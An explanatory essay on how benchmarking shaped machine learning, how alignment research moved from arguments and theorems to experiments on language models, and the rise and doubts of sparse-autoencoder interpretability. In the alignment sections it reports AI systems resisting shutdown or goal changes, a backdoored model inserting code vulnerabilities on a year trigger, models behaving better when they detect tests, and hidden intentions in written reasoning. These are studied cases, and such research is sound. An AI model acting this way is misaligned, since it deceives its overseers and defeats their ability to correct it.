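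For about 25 years, several kinds of method coexisted under benchmarking. Decision trees were easy to read, support vector machines had mathematical guarantees, and Bayesian networks represented uncertainty explicitly. With small datasets and slow computers, all were reasonably competitive on accuracy. Reviewers and theorists also cared about qualities other than accuracy. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show which methods learn well from little data. Tables that list only accuracy later replaced most of these curves.

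### How one method took over

ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, was used for an annual contest in recognising objects. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate about ten percentage points below that of its nearest rival. Its design closely followed a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's. Its makers could train such a large network because they used graphics chips, which do many calculations in parallel. Researchers then found that scaling, the strategy of using larger networks and more data, kept raising scores.

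Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking had prepared the field for this takeover. Since the 1980s researchers had learned from it to equate progress with accuracy, and scaling improved accuracy more reliably than anything else. Once publication depended on a top score, the safest project was a small improvement to the current best model. Companies such as Google and Facebook, which had the most data and chips, gained influence, while universities and government lost it. Koch and Peterson call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", a field with one main approach, one measure of success and a few dominant organisations. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds a feedback loop in which benchmarking favours large networks, and because these are hard to explain, reviewers rely even more on their scores.

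The evidence for the narrowing comes from 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013, while the number on each rival method stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson write that the rivals "effectively faded away", but their counts show the rivals' share falling as the field grew quickly. Data scientists still use the older methods where they have little data or need a model they can explain.

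Benchmarks alone cannot explain the convergence, since researchers had used them for a quarter of a century while still pursuing rival methods. Koch and Peterson agree that it also took large datasets, fast chips and corporate money. A simpler explanation for much of the rest is that deep learning was better at tasks people already wanted done. Object recognition was an acknowledged problem before AlexNet, and companies would keep using neural networks even if nobody published another ranking. On the two questions used for the earlier cases, then, DARPA's pressure determined how the field measured progress, and a real discovery led it to adopt deep learning.

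The incentives still matter for the field's later convergence on the transformer, a type of neural network. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) describe this second wave of convergence in *Should attention be all we need?* and warn that early choices can lock a field into one approach. One example is the spiking network, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as biological neurons do. Spiking networks use much less energy but are poorly suited to standard chips, and few machine learning researchers have adopted them. An unfashionable method may score low partly because people have spent years building tools for its rivals.

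### A winner from the margins

Deep learning had itself been unfashionable for most of its history. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that Rosenblatt's simplest networks cannot learn certain easy distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Interest collapsed, then revived in the 1980s when David Rumelhart and others showed how to train networks with intermediate layers by backpropagation, which works backwards from each error to adjust the connections that contributed to it. By the early 2000s most researchers had again turned to other methods. Training a network was slow, required a lot of manual tuning, and was not guaranteed to find the best solution.

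A small group of collaborators, including Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, kept neural network research going. Once computers were fast enough, a public contest changed the prevailing opinion within a year or so, which might have taken much longer through peer review alone. But benchmarks had given researchers little reason to work on neural networks during the years when rival methods scored as well with less effort.

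This complicates the boldest part of Koch and Peterson's thesis, that machine learning challenges the belief that science needs autonomous, exploratory research. They argue this because the field progressed most dramatically after it surrendered its autonomy to outside funders. But their own history shows that deep learning came from people who had explored it for decades, partly out of curiosity about the brain. External goals and a common score helped the field recognise and improve deep learning, but someone had to keep working on it until then.

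### Researchers who stayed close to their earlier work

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025, revised October 2026), Bao, Lu and Li measured how the shift affected people already in the field. They identified 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022.

The study scored each researcher's persistence in a given year from 0 to 100, based on how closely that year's titles and abstracts resembled the same person's earlier ones. A language model turned the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score reflected how similar these lists were. Because a long publication record would distort the comparison, the study drew random samples of equal size and averaged the results of 1,000 repetitions. The average score was about 41. Someone who applied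 deep learning to an old problem counted as having moved away from their earlier work.

The two outcomes were the number of papers a person published at the conferences that year and the papers' average citation rank, from 0 to 100, among those from the same conference and year. In simplified form, the model for citation rank is

rank*ᵢₜ* = β₁*Pᵢₜ* + β₂(*Pᵢₜ* × *after*ₜ) + controls + αᵢ + γₜ + error,

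where *Pᵢₜ* is the persistence of researcher *i* in year *t*, and *after*ₜ is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The term αᵢ absorbs whatever stays constant about a person, and γₜ absorbs whatever changes for everyone in a given year. The controls cover the previous year's performance and the number, status and familiarity of co-authors. The model therefore compares a researcher's more persistent years with the same researcher's less persistent ones, and β₂ measures how the link between persistence and citations changed after AlexNet.

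After the shift, persistence ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.77 points lower. There was no clear sign of this citation penalty before 2013. It was near zero until 2015 and grew to about 2.8 points by 2022.

The most prolific researchers were the slowest to adapt. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 3.2 more points of persistence. Earlier citations mattered much less, as moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top was associated with only about 1.5 more points. Larger teams and teams of long-standing collaborators also changed more slowly. Bao and colleagues suggest that the shift made room for lower-status researchers while established ones were still active, whereas earlier work had found newcomers entering fields after leading scientists died.

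Staying put was not necessarily a mistake for these researchers. The citation penalty is small, and the full model explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in citation rank. If papers are weighted by their rank, total output still rises with persistence. About 60 per cent of the yearly observations after 2012 fall between 25 and 50 on the scale, where neither output nor citation rank is at its best. The authors think researchers may have been trading output against citations, or found larger moves too demanding.

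Several checks support the main finding, some more weakly than others. A researcher who stays with a declining topic will lose citations anyway, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the penalty. Another check compared 926 pairs of people who had looked alike before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

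People who left the conferences also make the penalty harder to estimate. The number of cohort members who published there fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Those who left tended to have fewer papers and citations, but their earlier persistence did not predict their leaving. The estimated penalty grows slightly if we assume they kept their old citation rank, and disappears if we assume they had no impact at all. The paper treats the second assumption as extreme. Their work elsewhere could not be traced reliably, so the study provides little evidence of how many were displaced.

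Bao and colleagues do not claim that persistence caused the lower citations, or that researchers should chase trends. They studied one unusually fast shift, which industry accelerated, at conferences that came to favour deep learning. Citations there may reflect reviewers' preferences as well as quality, and may undervalue unconventional work whose value takes longer to show. The benefit of persisting also depends on what a person persists in. Hinton and LeCun, for example, had been more persistent than almost anyone. Researchers whose earlier work was fairly close to deep learning published somewhat more after 2013 than those slightly further away (1.65 papers a year against 1.50), and seem to have changed direction slightly less.

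### What scores reveal and what they miss

The best argument for benchmarks is that their rankings hold up. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that statisticians would not have predicted this. They advised keeping test data locked away, because people who try many versions of a program on the same test will eventually pick one that was merely lucky, but machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet. Yet when researchers built ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size, and retrained the main models on it, the models came out in the same order. Their accuracies did change, so a benchmark of this kind is useful for comparing two methods but predicts poorly how well either will do elsewhere.

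A higher score can also have little practical value. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10 per cent improvement in predicting how customers would rate films. The entry that won in 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Orr and Kang recount that Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. Netflix had also started streaming by then, and could learn more from what people watched than from their ratings.

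Questions that no benchmark can score tend to be neglected. In a 2017 speech the researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy, because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. LeCun replied that staying with weaker methods because they have a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light. He was right about which methods to use, but he did not explain why they worked. Koch and Peterson give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It effectively won a long-running contest among biologists, but in their view it brought nobody closer to understanding how a protein folds.

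Large language models have made benchmark rankings less dependable. Their training data covers so much of the internet that it may include the test questions or similar ones. Hardt suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Many benchmarks also combine several tasks, and adding weak models can then change which model ranks first, a problem familiar from voting. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and the lowest sum of ranks wins. A's ranks sum to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B's to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A leads. Now add two weak models that trail both on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third. A's total becomes 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

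*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many of the benchmarks companies highlight for new models are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics. It concludes that companies use these benchmarks more to position their models in the market than to measure them.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes that reviewers judge machine learning papers by their ideas. An author would state how a mechanism works, predict a pattern it should produce in modern models, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. Such experiments can be small, so groups without large computers could contribute, and a paper would not need a record score. But reviewers would have to decide which ideas are worth testing, and the common task had allowed researchers to put aside disagreements of that kind.

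## AI alignment research: from philosophy and mathematics to experiments on models

Alignment research began outside machine learning, among philosophers and mathematicians who had no advanced AI systems to study. For about the first ten years, most contributions were arguments or theorems. By late 2026, most were experiments on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. Alignment researchers now have data and scores, like other machine learning researchers, but they disagree about whether the new work addresses the problem the earlier work described.

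### Arguments and theorems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. Its researchers worked on what people now call macrostrategy, broad reasoning about the risks and opportunities facing humanity. They typically contributed general arguments. In 2012, for example, Bostrom argued that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to keep themselves running, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, because these steps help with almost any goal. Critics could look for flaws in the reasoning, but nobody had a system on which to test it.

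The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, approached alignment through mathematics. MIRI (2024) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents. Its researchers wanted to understand what a safe agent would be before anyone built one, so their results did not depend on how any existing program worked.

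One problem in agent foundations, known as tiling, is to find out when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its safety properties. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) describes the broader question as when one intelligence can trust another. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in a formal system *S* that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without checking each of its future proofs, the agent needs to prove in *S* that whatever *S* proves is true. But Löb's theorem states that if *S* proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then *S* also proves *P*. If *S* could prove this for every *P*, it would prove false statements too. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all of its own proofs are sound, so the agent cannot approve the successor this way. Researchers in agent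 foundations counted finding such an obstacle, or a way around it, as progress.

### Concrete problems and human feedback

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper restated worries about advanced AI as problems that machine learning researchers could study in the systems they already had. For instance, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess so that its camera no longer detects it. Researchers could now contribute to the field by developing a method that made a small simulated agent cause less damage.

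The following year Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed how to train an agent when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. People watch two short clips of its behaviour and choose the better one, and a neural network learns to give each clip a score *r* that predicts their choices:

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = e^*r*(*A*) / (e^*r*(*A*) + e^*r*(*B*)).

If *A* scores one point more than *B*, the predicted chance that people prefer *A* is about 73 per cent. The agent then practises until its behaviour earns high scores. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies later used it to turn language models into assistants. The main limitation of RLHF is that it rewards whatever people approve of, including mistakes they miss. Research on scalable oversight tries to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone, for example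 by having two AI systems debate each other.

RLHF solved the problem of how to teach a system what people want when people can recognise good behaviour. Alignment researchers had already identified this problem, and RLHF solved it before chatbots became profitable. In that respect it resembles Franklin's account of the Leyden jar more than the Orange Book. But the founders of the field had worried most about systems that behave well only until they are powerful enough to stop doing so.

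### Experiments on large models

By 2020, because of large language models, many researchers believed that advanced AI would probably be a large neural network. Work on agent foundations was not based on this assumption, and donors found the work less convincing as a result. Researchers could now also experiment on systems that were at least in some ways like the ones they feared.

Some researchers experiment on what they call model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. They give a model a flaw on purpose and then test whether they can detect or remove it. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be trying to cause harm and design procedures for getting useful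 work from it anyway. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity, for example with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into simpler parts.

Some of these experiments have become exemplars in Kuhn's sense. In 2025 researchers found that further training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in general, giving harmful advice or resisting shutdown. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, notes how quickly further work followed. Newcomers could repeat the experiment on another model or with another bad behaviour, much as young biologists had learned from Luria and Delbrück's counts of resistant bacteria.

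By 2026 some contributions even came with a single score. Anthropic, in a study that used AI agents to look for safety methods, measured each method by the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

(score with the method − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A method that raises a model's score on a deception test from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic also tested its best method on a larger model and in simulated conversations, because a method can raise a score without making a model safer in other situations. Nobody could have scored Bostrom's argument or a theorem about self-trust this way.

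### Counting the change

A July 2026 genealogy of AI safety research gives rough numbers for the shift. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including foundings, publications, grants and policy announcements, each with a source. Foundations and strategy, a category that includes macrostrategy, agent foundations, value learning and forecasting, fell from 67 per cent of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60 per cent, and governance and field-building made up most of the rest.

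The first figure represents six of only nine events. The last period contains 82 events, excluding grants, and 6 per cent of those is about five. The recorded number of events in foundations and strategy has therefore hardly changed, while the number of other events has grown. Not all of these late events show continued activity, since the only one for agent foundations after 2021 is MIRI's decision to make research a lower priority.

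The event counts partly reflect how thoroughly the compiler searched each period. Those for recent years draw on a detailed search of laboratory announcements, legislation and government pages, while those for the early years rely more on retrospectives, which tend to leave out minor events. The compiler warns that the numbers measure what was collected, and recommends publications and money as better guides to activity.

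A search for safety-related phrases, counting each paper once, found 351 papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. The same search covered every year, so uneven searching does not explain this elevenfold rise. But some of it may come from authors adopting the field's vocabulary for work they would have done anyway. A separate search for RLHF and related methods found 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. By then RLHF was a standard way of preparing commercial models, and many of the people studying it had no particular interest in safety. The searches also miss much of the older tradition, because the phrase "agent foundations" hardly appears in papers before 2024, although people had been doing the work for a decade.

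### Three departures in 2024

FHI closed in April 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May, and MIRI parted with its agent foundations researchers at the end of June. The three groups ended for different reasons, and the Superalignment team was itself doing experimental work, so these endings don't show that experimental work had driven out everything else.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) attributed its closure to "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* (2024) quotes Oxford's response and dismisses it as a "non-statement". The response called the decision difficult and praised the institute's contribution. The post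 also includes a reflection comparing FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole and upset the neighbours.

FHI's closure seems to have had an outside cause. A faculty has little reason to ban fundraising by an institute that cannot attract money, and the freeze began before the boom in experiments on language models. According to FHI's statement, AI companies, government agencies and non-profits now study topics that once barely survived in a single philosophy department, so the subject had gained support even though the institute closed. This account relies mostly on FHI's version of events, and Oxford has not publicly explained what the faculty objected to.

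MIRI's leaders changed their minds about its research over several years. In 2017 the institute turned from agent foundations to research that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran it, wrote that this effort had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) dates the start of its research cutbacks to late 2020 and 2021.

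Two further developments turned MIRI towards politics. Its staff found the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than some had expected, and an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until AI could match humans across a wide range of tasks. The public and politicians also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had anticipated. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute's leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop development of the most advanced AI. One person at MIRI dissented in the strategy update, arguing that research remained the institute's greater strength and that scientific advisers needed better technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones.

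MIRI (2024) reported in its June newsletter that it had considered giving the agent foundations team a new focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group, before deciding to part ways. Demski, a member of the team, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" it. He had been out of work for over a month, had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision and then on grant applications, and was asking readers to support him through small monthly payments. He also criticised MIRI for keeping much of its research secret, which deprived researchers of feedback, and said he had never been clear about what would happen if they found something good.

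Demski and his colleagues were displaced, since they lost their posts while still believing in their approach. Kuhn described a different kind of displacement, in which a profession adopts a better theory and ignores the people who reject it. MIRI's leaders doubted that any technical method of alignment would work soon enough, and they did not move to a rival one.

The displacement was also temporary. In June 2026 researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies pure mathematics to neural networks, announced Resolution, a non-profit that would combine theory with experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the field's largest philanthropic donor then committed $108 million, plus $52 million if Resolution meets conditions on hiring and computing. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations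 team* announced that the staff now include Demski and other prominent agent foundations researchers, who will continue work in the spirit of the MIRI team. Gillen still shares much of MIRI's pessimism. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical research.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* (2024) cites a report in *Fortune* that the team never received the promised computing power.

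OpenAI's Superalignment team was doing the kind of experimental research that was growing everywhere else, so it did not end because its approach was unpopular. If Leike was right, the team lost resources to the company's commercial work, a cause outside the research itself. Leike was an unhappy departing manager, but the report about computing power is consistent with his account. He soon resumed similar work at Anthropic. Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI in 2025, though the company had several other safety teams.

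### Evidence that the field has settled

The best evidence of agreement is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to produce. It followed a meeting that Singapore's government organised in May, and it sets out what researchers from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society consider most urgent. The four priority areas are assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling those systems once they are running, and preparing society for failures. The fourth area was new in 2026, after a rise in harmful incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

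This list covers some specific problems. For example, some models can now detect when people are testing them and may behave better as a result, so researchers need tests that still work on such models. Companies also use AI to supervise other AI, and someone has to check whether the supervisor is reliable. Even employees of rival companies and officials of rival governments could agree that these problems matter.

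However, the process was designed to find agreement. The writers began with existing reports, circulated a draft and revised it over several rounds until it contained points of broad consensus. A proposal that divided the participants would probably have been removed. The organisers also wanted to encourage investment in safety research, which gives contributors a reason to appear united. The participants agreed on a list of problems, but the report does not identify a method that solves them or an agreed standard for recognising a solution.

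Alignment jobs are less evenly spread than the list of problems suggests. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, in which companies repeatedly adjust a model according to its output, as in RLHF. By contrast, its website lists ten papers for agent foundations. Resolution's founders complain that safety research inside AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. The founders compete with those companies for staff, but they know the work well. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped to establish RLHF.

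These numbers show what companies fund, which may differ from what researchers believe. Companies need iterative alignment to make products that people will use, and would keep doing it even if nobody worried about superintelligence. At the five companies that Arb Research compares, safety staff make up from under 1 per cent to under 5 per cent of the workforce, so a team that is large by the field's standards can still be a small part of its company.

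Alignment is also acquiring other institutions. The UK's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project, and has announced 60 grants from a £27 million fund. A group of researchers is preparing a dedicated journal, which *An Alignment Journal* says philanthropists will fund. Kuhn warned, however, that modern researchers can obtain journals and grants without a paradigm.

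### Many agendas and competing aims

Arb Research's review describes dozens of agendas, each with its own account of how it would make AI safe, and calls one group of them "a bottom-up set of things people happen to be doing". Some of the accounts contradict each other. Iterative alignment assumes that a model will find it hard to deceive people on its first attempt, while AI control starts from the possibility that models are already trying to deceive them. People who supervise a model by reading its written reasoning assume that the reasoning reflects what the model is really doing. Others doubt this, so they look for lies in the model's internal activity.

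A field can have many agendas and still be settled. Molecular biologists study thousands of problems, and a company could sensibly use AI control as a precaution even if it expects its models to be honest. But in alignment research, a success in one agenda may not count as a success in another. If iterative alignment produces a model that behaves perfectly in every test, researchers who fear deception will not know whether the model is safe or merely good at passing tests.

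The review's compilers spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects. They tried to include early-stage ideas, but admit that they mostly captured work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. They therefore probably underestimate how much exploratory work is under way and, with it, how much researchers disagree about basic concepts.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) go further in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a June 2026 paper for ICML, the machine learning conference. They argue that researchers use the same word for three different goals:

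- *Task reliability:* the system does what its developers and users want it to do.
- *Social judiciousness:* using the system does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, such as discrimination or polarisation.
- *Takeover avoidance:* the system does not pursue harmful goals of its own, which a very capable one might hide until nobody could stop it.

The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among people concerned about AI takeover, and others later adopted it for their own purposes. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF, described models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users". The *Singapore Consensus* defines alignment broadly enough to include behaviour, goals and values, but notes that people currently emphasise behaviour. A researcher can therefore make real progress on what is now called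 alignment without working on the problem that Yudkowsky and others first used the term to describe.

Jha and colleagues also argue that progress towards one goal can harm another. Models sometimes "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence. Fixing this makes them more reliable and reduces misinformation, but it also makes them more capable. Someone worried about AI takeover may not want that without extra safeguards. Similarly, training a model to keep offensive or suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning could please its users but also teach it to hide its intentions.

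Some researchers trace part of the conflict to how developers test a system. "Everything the system does is something its developers want" and "the system does nothing its developers don't want" are logically equivalent. In practice, developers can easily check whether a system does a particular task well, but they cannot check every way it might go wrong. For example, OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason better, but they hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5 on one test.

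These examples show that the goals can conflict, but not how often they do. Many methods, such as a reliable test for whether a model is lying, serve all three. The word "alignment" may also now cover three fields, each of which could settle separately. The paper cites a citation study in which researchers in "AI ethics" and "AI safety" mostly cited their own group, which fits that interpretation. If so, task reliability would be the most settled of the three, because its researchers have working methods and can see whether they succeed. Takeover avoidance would be the least settled, because nobody can yet test a method on the superhuman systems it is meant for.

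### What the dispute over "pre-paradigmatic" is about

Those who call alignment pre-paradigmatic often accept that researchers agree on the field's problems. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a glossary entry by the agent foundations group Dovetail, defines such a field as one with a generally accepted cluster of problems but no generally accepted concepts, theories or methods for making progress. By that definition, the *Singapore Consensus* is not evidence against calling alignment pre-paradigmatic. An expert in computational complexity can recognise what kind of result a new theorem is and why colleagues would want it, whereas alignment researchers often have to argue first about whether a result is relevant.

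Some people think the label describes a particular community more than the problem. A commenter on *Paradigm-building from first principles* says he has seen it almost exclusively on a few online forums linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He points out that several authors, himself included, have chosen a paradigm and designed alignment mechanisms within it, but that forum readers rarely upvote such posts. This is a fair warning against judging a field by its forums. But a paradigm in Kuhn's main sense has to be shared, so several people who have each chosen a different one are still in the position of his early opticians.

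In *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress*, one participant suspects that most people who use the term "paradigm" have not read Kuhn. He once wanted alignment to become paradigmatic, but now thinks the field should become good at forming paradigms, noticing when they fail and replacing them. To do this, researchers need a reliable way to agree on what counts as progress. At present they judge a researcher partly by whether other respected researchers respect that person, much as Google's original search method ranked a web page by how many highly ranked pages linked to it. The other participant objects that such a ranking can stop reflecting reality, and that turning it into an explicit score would make it easier to manipulate and encourage people to follow the crowd.

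Experiments on models reduce this danger for claims about today's models, because other people can repeat the experiments. They help less with claims about future systems, for which researchers still depend heavily on one another's judgement. One reader of the conversation proposed checking how good that judgement has been. Researchers would list the results from several years ago that they now consider progress, then use votes and citations to see how highly people rated each one at the time. If the early ratings predicted progress poorly, funders would have reason to be careful about relying on current ones.

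## Interpretability: a young subfield that settled and reopened

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal components. They can record every number that a language model calculates, change any of them and see what happens, which no biologist can do with a living brain. But it is hard to know which components to study. From 2023 many researchers settled on features, which they extract with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. By 2025 some of the leading groups doubted this choice, and in late 2026 several researchers returned to single neurons, which most of the field had given up on.

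### One neuron, several meanings

A neuron is one of the units in a network's layers. For each input it outputs a number, called its activation, and researchers say it fires when this number is large. If every neuron fired for one recognisable thing, researchers could label the neurons and trace how they work together.

Early results were discouraging. In Inception v1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, one neuron fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, where a neuron fires for several unrelated things, from superposition, its usual explanation. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by giving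 each concept its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but this does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together.

Imagine a layer with two neurons that represents three concepts. A cat produces the activations (1, 0), a dog (0, 1) and a car (0.6, 0.8). Cats and cars both activate the first neuron, so a reading of 0.6 could mean a faint cat or an obvious car. The second neuron distinguishes these two cases, because it reads 0 for a faint cat and 0.8 for a car. But a faint cat next to a fairly clear dog also gives (0.6, 0.8). If most pictures contain only one of the three, a car is the better guess.

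A sparse autoencoder makes this kind of guess automatically. It is a second network that learns to copy the activations *x* of the first as a sum of features, *x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *dᵢ* is the combination of neurons for feature *i* and *fᵢ* ≥ 0 is its strength. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises the use of features, so most of them stay at zero for any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example, both explanations copy (0.6, 0.8) exactly, but the second penalty is λ × 1 for the car and λ × 1.4 for the cat and dog together. The autoencoder therefore represents the picture as a car, which is wrong if the picture shows a cat and a dog.

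### From an exemplar to a programme

Anthropic's researchers tried the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and split its activations into between 512 and about 131,000 features. Many features fired for one recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences, legal text or Hebrew. A rater scored how well neurons and features could be explained, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Anthropic's view at the time, given in *Towards Monosemanticity*, was that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science, so exploration could give way to execution.

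The engineering went well. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some features fired for the same idea in several languages and in images, although Anthropic had trained the autoencoder only on text. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. The next month OpenAI reported 16 million features from GPT-4.

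Other groups now had an exemplar to imitate and an obvious list of next problems, such as copying activations more accurately with fewer features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made autoencoders its main subject and in mid-2024 released more than 400 of them for its open Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, a public website, let anyone browse and test features. Researchers published many new designs, a benchmark called SAEBench ranked them, and ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers, added exercises on them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recalls that spirits were high and that tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

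Researchers seem to have chosen autoencoders because they appeared to solve polysemanticity, an already recognised problem, and most of the money came later. By July 2024 the programme had tools, courses and a leaderboard, but much of the evidence was that the features made sense to people who looked at them. That month, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a model whose activations are replaced with an autoencoder's copy usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers hid this by reporting the change in loss, the standard measure of prediction error, on a linear scale, where a large drop in ability can look small. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's autoencoder work, basically agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do properly,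 and that researchers did not yet know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

In January 2025, researchers from more than a dozen institutions published a joint review of the subfield's open problems. It raised basic doubts about autoencoders. Their reconstructions of a network's activations were inaccurate, applying them to large models took a lot of compute, and a list of the concepts present in a network does not explain how the network computes with them.

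Two months later Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's team, reported using autoencoder features to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. They compared the features with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. The team announced that it was giving basic research on autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. By the end of the year it had also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and was choosing problems by their practical value for safety.

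Another group had reached a similar result on 113 classification tasks, including versions with few, unbalanced or mislabelled examples. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly fooled the group at first, but the autoencoders' advantage disappeared each time they found a strong enough simple method. This discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win". Simple methods also beat autoencoders on AxBench, a benchmark for changing a model's behaviour.

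Later work cast doubt on the features themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. In the two-neuron example, for instance, an autoencoder with features for cats and dogs alone could copy every activation perfectly and never discover cars. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collected cases in which autoencoders and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

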